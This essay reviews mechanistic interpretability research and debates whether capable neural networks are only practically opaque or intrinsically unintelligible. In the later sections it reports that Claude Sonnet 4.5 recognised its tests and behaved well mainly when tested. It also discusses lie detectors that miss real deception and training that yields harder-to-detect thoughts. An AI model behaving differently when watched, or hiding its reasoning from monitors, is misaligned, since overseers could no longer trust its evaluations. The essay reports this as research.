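Chris Olah of Anthropic worried that most of a model's features may be too rare for any affordable autoencoder to find. He compared them to dark matter, which astronomers know about only from its gravity. Barez and colleagues list other faults in autoencoders, including features that never activate, duplicate others, or differ from one training run to the next.

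Whether dark matter makes a model practically opaque or intrinsically unintelligible depends on the question. Each rare feature may be as easy to grasp as a London borough once someone has found it, and a bigger autoencoder will find more of them, so the opacity is practical for questions about single features. But nobody could hold a billion features in mind. If an account of everything a model might do has to mention every rare feature, the model is intrinsically unintelligible to a human who asks for that account.

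### Tracing circuits in a commercial model

A list of features does not explain how a model uses them. To find out, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement for a language model's ordinary layers that does roughly the same job using features instead of neurons. For any prompt, they can draw a graph of which features activate which others to produce the answer. The graph is only a hypothesis about how the original model works, so they test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

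Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses it.

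When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhyming words often became active before it began the second line. Altering these features changed how the line ended. The team found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. Some features estimate the size of the sum, while others act as a lookup table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produce 95. No group of features represents the full answer until the last layers.

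Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample.

Some of the failures have known causes. One is that the method takes the model's attention as given and doesn't explain it. When Haiku picked 1945 from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it had marked option B as correct, but not how it had recognised the date. When the model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software, nearly everything in the graph for that part of the prompt was unexplained error, so the researchers could not see where the refusal came from.

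The replacement can also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. In one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the replacement collapsed this into a single step. On a small 18-layer test model, the replacement matched the original's next-token prediction only half the time on prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

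Even a good graph can be too big to take in. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the influence on its important parts. That share fell to 70% when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 58% at 27 nodes. People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" meant "the sum ends in 5". They noticed such mistakes because they could check every two-digit sum, but features about, say, refusing a request can't be checked exhaustively.

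The quarter of prompts with a satisfying account were opaque only in practice, at least at the coarse level of those accounts. The other three quarters are weak evidence of intrinsic unintelligibility, because the method has known gaps, and the study of the 6502 microprocessor showed that weak methods can miss an explanation that exists. The shrinking graphs are more worrying, because they suggest that an account covering most of what happens for even one prompt may be too long for a person to follow.

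Researchers outside Anthropic can now check these methods. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented them and that one of the resulting tools works on openly available models with one to four billion weights.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling a finished one. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to follow.

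The team gave the networks simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without harming its performance. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. In the quotation circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention step then copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

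Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and used this to write inputs that fooled the network. Because their explanation revealed an unsuspected fault, it is more convincing than if it had only fitted known behaviour.

These networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the team had trouble making them much larger while keeping them easy to interpret. The experiment shows that these simple tasks have intelligible solutions, but that ordinary training doesn't usually produce them in so clear a form. It does not settle whether the tangled solution in an ordinary network is practically opaque or intrinsically unintelligible, because a sparse network may work differently.

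### Several explanations for one network

The small network that computes exclusive or has a second explanation besides count and cancel. For two inputs, the count in hidden unit h1 always equals "at least one is on" plus "both are on", where each statement is worth 1 if true and 0 if false. On this reading, the network computes "at least one" minus "both". The two explanations give the same output for every input, even if someone forces h2, the cancelling unit, to zero.

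The two accounts differ once both sums include a third input. If all three inputs are on, h1 is 3, as the counting account predicts, whereas "at least one" plus "all" can never exceed 2. So an adequate explanation has to cover slightly altered versions of a system.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for explanations of a small network that had learned the exclusive-or function. They found dozens of different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and many ways to interpret a typical circuit. Standard tests did not single out a single explanation.

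Research groups have also disagreed about real cases. McCracken and colleagues describe a disagreement over how networks combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. One team concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Another examined networks trained under the same conditions and concluded that they sort the permutations into groups instead. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found flaws in both accounts and proposed a third. When they tried to turn each account into a short proof of the networks' accuracy, only their own gave a useful guarantee.

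There is more room for disagreement about language models. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations of a model with eight billion weights, changing only the random starting values. In one comparison, only about 30% of the features matched. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found a version of the Clock in how language models add ordinary numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found estimates and lookup tables, but they think the two accounts may describe the same computation in different terms.

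Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to match a model's internal steps. This requirement rules out many rival explanations but not all, because people can divide the same computation into steps in more than one way.

Finding several explanations for the same network is not evidence for either kind of opacity. Two accounts are both adequate if researchers can use either to answer all the same questions correctly, just as pressure and deflected air both explain lift. If the accounts imply different behaviour for an altered network, at least one is wrong, and an experiment can usually show which. The practical danger is that researchers may stop at the first explanation that passes their tests. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

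Their survey still describes a gap between what AI models can do and what people know about how the models do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. It also leaves open whether current methods can detect the most serious failures, such as a model deceiving its testers.

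## Must a capable AI system be unintelligible?

The gap between what AI models can do and what people know about them may come from weak methods for studying them, in which case better methods can close it. But several writers argue that capable systems can't avoid this gap, because a system simple enough to explain would be too simple to be much use. Wolfram, for example, claims that most useful processes are not understandable. Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI.

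### Would a fully explained model be an expert system?

In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems. They interviewed specialists, wrote down what they learned as if-then rules, and had a computer apply the rules. These programs succeeded in some narrow fields but fell far short of today's language models. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns this history into a proof by contradiction:

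1. Suppose people could fully explain a language model.
2. They would then have a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that such rules can't capture.

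Cheng's argument shifts between two meanings of "expert system". The term means any set of rules when Cheng equates rules with expert systems, but only rules that people managed to write by hand when Cheng says that expert systems are weaker. A computer that applied a complete description of a language model would be an expert system in the first sense, and it would be as capable as the model because it would do exactly what the model does. History shows only that interviews with specialists never produced such a system.

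The small network that computes exclusive or already has a complete set of rules. Each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes its sum on unchanged, so if s is the sum of the two inputs, the whole network amounts to this:

- If s is 0 or less, output 0.
- If s is between 0 and 1, output s.
- If s is more than 1, output 2 − s.

The same method works for any network made only of such units, with one rule for each combination of on and off units. A person could read any one of these rules, but a layer of 512 units has up to 2⁵¹² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴, which is far too many to read.

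Cheng's argument therefore needs a stricter definition of a full explanation, as a set of rules short enough to grasp. Under that definition it is no longer a proof, because nobody has shown that language models can do more than any graspable set of rules could. The failure of expert systems is still some evidence for Cheng's conclusion, since capable people spent years on them. But those people were trying to get rules from experts, who often can't say how they do things, whereas people who study a network can read every weight and test any guess by changing the network.

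The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Even if no set of rules that people can grasp covers everything a model does, many of its valuable abilities might each have an explanation that people can grasp, just as someone who could never memorise an encyclopaedia can still learn any article in it.

Cheng's second argument is about why rules fail. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the angle of his wrist. Cheng calls this continuous coupling and holds that no number of discrete rules can capture it. By contrast, the sociologist Harry Collins had thought that physics could fully explain a skill such as riding a bicycle, but that riders can't calculate fast enough to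 use the explanation.

Collins's view fits neural networks better. Mathematicians describe coupled variables with equations all the time, and some of those equations, such as those for the two-weight linear network, have exact solutions. A network on a digital computer isn't continuous either, since a weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values. Neural networks are hard to understand because so many parts interact.

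Cheng also doubts that AI could supply the missing explanations, arguing that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from fully explaining itself and that a larger model would itself need explaining. But Gödel's theorem concerns which truths of arithmetic a set of axioms can prove. It doesn't stop a program from describing itself, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own complete code. People also don't have to understand a larger model to check its explanations, because they can test them by experiment. A more serious limit is that an AI can't produce an explanation people can understand if none exists.

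### Is there always a trade-off?

A milder claim is that people have to give up some capability for each gain in understanding. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the lost capability as expressivity. One type of model is more expressive than another if it can approximate every function the other can and some that it can't. Neural networks are extremely expressive, so they can fit complicated data.

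Expressivity describes what a model could learn, not what it has learned. The formula y = ax² + bx + c is more expressive than y = bx + c, but if fitting it to data gives a = 0, the result is a straight line. Likewise, a very expressive network may learn a simple function.

For some tasks an understandable model is nearly as accurate as an opaque one. In 2017 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues published a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret program that American courts use. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* reports that Rudin's team later tried to turn image-recognition networks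 into "glass boxes" that let doctors see how they reach their results.

Predicting arrests is a favourable case for simple rules, because only a few recorded facts help and neither COMPAS nor the short list of rules that matches it is very accurate. Language has far more regularities to learn, so this match is little evidence that a short list of rules could also match a chatbot.

### Grown systems and complex systems

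Dean Ball attributes the opacity of neural networks to how they form. In his AI policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he calls them emergent orders, which arise from human action but not human design. He took the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote about markets, and extends it to crystals, evolution and brains. Such orders come from a long search for whatever works, and Ball thinks they nearly always defy rational explanation.

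His own examples suggest that undesigned systems can be understood. Crystals are well explained. The charged particles in table salt, for instance, form a cubic lattice because that arrangement has less energy than the alternatives. The heart evolved without a designer, and in 1628 William Harvey explained it as a pump that drives blood round a circuit. Markets are only partly understood, since economists can explain why a bad harvest raises the price of wheat but can't predict the price on a given day. An undesigned system might not divide into neat parts, and Thompson's evolved circuit may not have, but people have to investigate it to find out.

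Ball's advice to lawmakers is more persuasive. A group of US senators suggested that Congress consider explainability requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Ball expects rules that demand perfect explanations to age badly, although he also thinks engineers can make networks fairly or even very predictable. His advice is sensible even if networks are only practically opaque, because a law has to apply to the systems that exist. But it doesn't justify dropping every demand for explanation. Amodei points out that the law already requires explanations for some kinds of decision. A bank can often tell an applicant which facts would have changed the result, without explaining the whole model.

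In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like weather or living things, with huge numbers of parts and many weak connections. They think researchers trying to explain these models should not begin with single neurons, just as meteorologists don't follow single molecules. They also note that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that people can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that if a model could be compressed by a factor of a billion, nobody would have needed such a big one.

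One transformer that learned to add modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, but one line of ordinary code does the same job. So training can produce a large network for a task with a short description, although nobody expects one line of code to replace a chatbot.

The comparison of sizes also assumes that a single paragraph has to answer every question. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) imposes the same requirement mathematically. It proves that a system and its explanation can't meet four conditions at once, including that people can interpret the explanation. To count as completely faithful, an explanation must describe the system's whole behaviour and distinguish it from any other system. Two models that differ on a single input would therefore need different explanations, though most people want to know far less than that.

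Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short description loses rare cases, and that the dangers often lie in those cases. But a top-down description loses them too. Their preferred method, representation engineering, finds a pattern of activity across many neurons that correlates with a property such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens that pattern. A pattern found in typical examples might not hold in unusual ones.

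They also list disappointing results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a network supposedly relied on. The maps from one method hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. A group at DeepMind spent months tracing one ability of the Chinchilla model, but its explanation fitted less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

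This record is a good reason to doubt particular methods, but it is weaker evidence about networks themselves. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves expect researchers to find useful descriptions at a higher level. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to such doubts by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study undaunted, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. These properties do give researchers better access to the system, but they don't guarantee an explanation, since Rule 30 is also closed and deterministic.

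### Giant inscrutable matrices

The weights between two layers of a neural network form a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularized the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he complains that nobody knows what goes on inside them. Researchers can graph a model's attention, but he wants to know whether the model was planning to kill people. He also thinks an AI's thoughts probably don't consist of human concepts, so they might make no sense to people even if someone decoded the numbers.

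A model is practically opaque if its thoughts are understandable but hard to read from its numbers, and intrinsically unintelligible if no person could follow the thoughts themselves. The features that researchers have found so far are reassuringly familiar, such as Texas, the Golden Gate Bridge and possible rhymes. But people can only label concepts they recognise, so any alien concepts would tend to remain in the part of the model that nobody has explained.

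The blogger 1a3orn replied in 2023, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, that matrices may be the most legible option available. Every intelligent animal has a brain made of many simple, connected units, and in one field after another, neural networks outperformed the systems that programmers had spent decades trying to build without such units. Capable systems therefore probably need these units. A network on a computer is the easiest kind to study, because it computes in a fixed order and anyone can copy it. Brain cells fire at irregular times, and reading the strength of even one connection in a physical imitation of a brain might be a huge job.

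1a3orn also argues that models are hard to understand because of what they learn. People write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so any system that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand, whatever it was made of.

1a3orn is probably right about how much a model has to know, but goes too far in saying that deep learning has little or nothing to do with the problem. Gao and colleagues trained sparse transformers that used far smaller circuits than ordinary ones for the same simple tasks, so the extra complexity in ordinary networks must come from how people build and train them.

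In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth questioned whether the alternatives to deep learning are easier to interpret. He considers a well-known diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks clear with these labels, but a program that uses it works just as well if someone replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings. An investigator then has to work out what each item stands for, which is the same job as working out what a neuron responds to.

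Size still matters, as a comment on the post points out. There are only 120 ways to match five labels to five items, and anyone who watched the weather would soon find the right one. It's fair to call a model that needs five numbers easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but people can't follow a model that needs a trillion or a quadrillion. So using logic makes a system intelligible only if it keeps the system small, or if people choose the parts and know what each one means.

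### Simple learners with complicated knowledge

By 2025 the dispute had turned to what people should want instead of matrices. A capable system needs millions of facts, such as that tyres are usually black except when they are muddy. If programmers typed them all in, the program would be too long for anyone to read. If the system learns them, its code can be short and clear, but today's networks already have short, clear code.

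A learning algorithm can be easy to understand even when the knowledge it produces is not. Imagine a program that counts how often each word follows each other word, and always predicts the most frequent successor. The algorithm fits in one sentence, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, its knowledge is a table of 2.5 billion counts. Nobody could memorise the table, but each count has an obvious meaning, such as the number of times "pepper" followed "and". A neural network's algorithm is also short, but a single weight has no such meaning. A reasonable version of Yudkowsky's complaint would be that people should look for a learner that stores its knowledge in a form they know in advance. The word counter does this, but the text it produces is very poor.

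Cole Wyeth doubts that an elegant algorithm would help. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, he predicts that a short program for intelligence would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He cites Legg's theorem about predictors and the fact that perfectly compressed data look random. But a compressed novel also looks random, and it can be read once it is decompressed. Networks are not perfectly compressed either, since researchers can often remove large parts of them. It is harder to answer Wyeth's safety concern that a system trained by a simple, well-chosen rule may still learn to pursue something else.

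Some people would restrict how developers build AI, so that nobody has to make sense of an arbitrary finished system. Similarly, it's easy to write a program that is sure to stop, such as one that counts down from ten, but it can be very hard to tell whether an unknown program will stop. Restricted AI might consist of separate modules connected by narrow channels, or of a small, readable part that sets the goals and a large store of facts that nobody needs to read in full. Current language models have no such division, because the same weights hold the facts and do the reasoning.

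Wing designers accept a restriction of this kind when they keep to shapes that their theory covers, and they lose little by it. The restriction has been a greater burden in AI, where Gao's sparse networks needed far more computation than ordinary networks of the same ability.

### Complete explanations or tools for particular tasks

In December 2025 two researchers set out opposite plans for interpretability research. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, aims to understand neural networks completely. He compares this to using a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer look inside a program as it runs. Programmers without one add lines that print selected values, and may be misled for a long time. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of AI.

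Gao admits that complete understanding "might not even be possible", and that all existing methods score zero on the strictest tests. But he sees steady progress on easier tests. In 2022 researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour of a language model. Gao's team can explain similarly complex behaviours in its sparse networks using about half a dozen channels and neurons. He hopes the next step will be a fully interpretable network as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

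Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers pick a problem that matters for safety, find a *proxy task* they can measure on today's models, and try the simplest method first.

Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction in the model's activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and subtracted it to make the model less aware that it was being tested. The rate then rose to about 8%. The researchers did this without knowing how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years,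 did no better than this simple method.

Success on a proxy task can be misleading. Google DeepMind itself notes that a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss real deception. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that success on a proxy is informative only if the method has found structure that also matters outside the proxy, and whether it has is a question about how the model works. Yudkowsky adds that training a model to avoid the thoughts a detector catches partly trains it to have thoughts that are harder to detect.

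Gao's plan can succeed completely only if large networks are opaque in practice rather than intrinsically unintelligible, and if researchers have the resources to look for the explanation. Nanda's can succeed even if no person could ever understand the whole network, as long as some important questions about it have usable answers. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence in a system's safety.

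A commenter on Gao's post argues that complete understanding is impossible even when limited to one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, a person would have to check the whole network for hidden structure that might change it. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to prove that small errors in a tiny network don't build up. This is a strong objection to claims of certainty, but an uncertain explanation can still be better than a guess.

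The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely full understanding is and how much research effort to devote to it. Google's team doesn't rule out Gao's goal, and Gao grants that less ambitious work can bring more immediate value. Barez and colleagues see networks designed to be interpretable as a mixture of the two approaches, because building such networks uses practical engineering to pursue full understanding. They think it unclear whether these networks will ever provide it.

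### Relying on a system without a full theory

Passengers rely on aircraft even though nobody can calculate all the turbulence around them. This often encourages people who want to use AI before they understand it, but aircraft certification depends on more than good test results.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), the target for large aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 340 years. Engineers reach the target because they specify and understand each component and can work out how it might fail. They know what a wing, a valve and a line of software are supposed to do, even though they don't know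 where each eddy in the airflow goes.

Several other conditions help, and AI systems meet only some of them:

| What helps with aircraft | A camera system that finds the runway | A general chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|
| A few quantities, such as speed and angle, describe the conditions | Partly, since pictures vary in countless ways | No |
| Pilots can stay within the tested conditions | Mostly | Developers can limit its powers but hardly its topics |
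| Behaviour between two tested points is usually similar to both | Often, with no guarantee | Often, with no guarantee |
| The machine can't tell a test from real use | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No, for some models |
| The certified version is the one in service | Yes, if nobody changes the weights | Often not |

Operating limits carry over best to AI systems. European regulators have proposed guidance for the less autonomous uses of machine learning in aviation. The developer would define the conditions that a system is qualified for, and monitors would check its input while it runs. The guidance also proposes monitoring the output and the system's internal representation of the situation, so even regulators who don't expect a full explanation want some information about the system's internal workings.

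Safety margins and backups carry over badly from aircraft to neural networks. An airliner's structure must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can add metal to a part that is too weak. Nobody knows what to add to a chatbot to make it 50% less likely to mislead a customer. Two independent instruments that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, but two copies of the same network will fail together because they make the same mistake on the same input.

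Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests, which a wing in a wind tunnel cannot do, so its record of perfect behaviour was very little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. People need some access to the internals of models like this to know what their tests are measuring.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, fits neural networks particularly badly. It requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code back to the requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that a trained network has nothing to trace, because no requirement specifies its weights. It also cites a lack of determinism, but this is less convincing, since a network with fixed weights and no random choices can give the same output every time. The first aviation standard written for AI was not due until December 2026. A review cited in *On the Applicability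 of Safety Nets* (2026) found that mathematical proof, monitoring and restrictions on design each cover only some of what certification requires.

Developers also keep changing their models after release, so a certificate for one version isn't enough. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes safety cases that engineers update with evidence from use and withdraw if that evidence contradicts the safety case.

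The simpler lesson Cheng draws from unintelligibility is that people should distrust AI models and limit what they can do. No country protects its nuclear weapons just by educating the guards well. The advice is good, but it doesn't depend on Cheng's proof, because it makes sense to limit a system that nobody has explained yet, whether or not anyone ever could.

The diagnosis matters more in the long run. If a network is only practically opaque, research can gradually replace the limits as engineers learn which parts they can trust and in what conditions. If it is intrinsically unintelligible for the questions that matter to safety, more research will not remove the need for limits, and engineers can avoid them only by building a different kind of system. If 1a3orn is right that most of the difficulty comes from the world itself, a different kind of system would help only if it also contained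 less knowledge of the world.

Limiting what a model can do doesn't remove every risk. A doctor could still get the wrong dose from a model that has no internet access and can't act by itself. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely at first on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it fail. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to stop working as the stakes rise.
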